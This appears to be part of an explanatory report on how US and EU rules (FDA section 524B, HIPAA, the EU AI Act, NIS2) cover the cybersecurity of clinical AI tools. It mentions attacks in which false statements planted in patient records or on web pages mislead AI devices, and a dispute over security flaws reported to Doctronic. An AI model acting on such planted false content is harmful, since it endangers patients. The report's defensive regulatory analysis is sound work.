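As of June 2026, FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency did not appear to have authorised any that used generative AI, and MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

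Innolitics disagrees, citing an UpDoc product that FDA cleared in December 2025 and that has a narrow language model function supervised by a clinician. The sources may be counting differently, because Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Either way, US device cybersecurity rules currently cover many image classifiers and very few language models.

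Decision support software that meets the four exemption criteria is not a device, so it can't be a cyber device. If the cardiology clinic's software met those criteria, its developer would have no duty under section 524B to assess attacks or fix flaws.

The Congressional Research Service explains that US law also excludes from the definition of a medical device software that serves as an electronic patient record or only stores and displays certain data. A record system that is not a device can therefore hold a false statement that misleads an AI device. Under FDA's guidance, the AI device's maker should consider the device's connection to the record system, but section 524B places no duty on the company that supplies that system.

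General chatbots fall outside medical device rules when their developers do not intend them for medical use, even if clinicians or patients use them that way. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks and protect them from intruders. Those duties concern the model as a whole, so they don't ensure that it will resist a false guideline on a web page.

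Section 524B may also leave out tools that hospitals build for themselves. It applies to whoever submits an application to FDA, and a hospital that never sells its software may not submit one. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, has argued that Congress should create a specific framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both treating these systems as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. In the EU, hospitals can make devices for their own use under lighter rules, but the devices must still meet the safety requirements in Annex I.

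The dispute between Mindgard and Doctronic shows one practical effect of these gaps. The maker of a cyber device must give FDA a plan for handling reports of security flaws, such as the two Mindgard said it sent to Doctronic. If Doctronic's system is part of medical practice, as the company maintains, Doctronic would not need such a plan.

### What hospital security rules add

Hospitals have security duties whether or not their software is a medical device. In the US, these come mainly from the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The rule applies to most healthcare providers, to insurers and to companies that handle patient information for them, so it covers many record systems and many AI tools that are exempt from medical device rules.

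The rule requires these organisations to assess risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient information. They must protect this information from improper alteration, verify the identity of anyone seeking access, and record and examine activity in their systems. These duties would help against an intruder who edited patient records, as happened at MediMap in New Zealand. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive requires larger healthcare providers to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents.

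HIPAA defines integrity as the absence of unauthorised alteration or destruction, so a record can meet that definition and still be false. If a patient lies or an authorised employee types a false history, the system stores the information exactly as it received it. A hospital could include this risk in its assessment, but the rule does not specifically require it to consider how an AI system might use a false statement.

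HIPAA generally does not cover a health app that a patient uses independently of a provider or insurer. The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule applies to some of these apps, as DLA Piper notes, but it covers unauthorised access to data, not the safety of the app's advice.

A patient who finds a false statement in their record can use HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule to ask for a correction. The organisation normally has 60 days to respond. It can refuse if it did not create the information, unless the patient has reason to believe the original author is no longer available. The woman in the cardiology case might therefore have to ask her family doctor's practice to correct the letter, while the clinic kept its own copy, which the software could read again.
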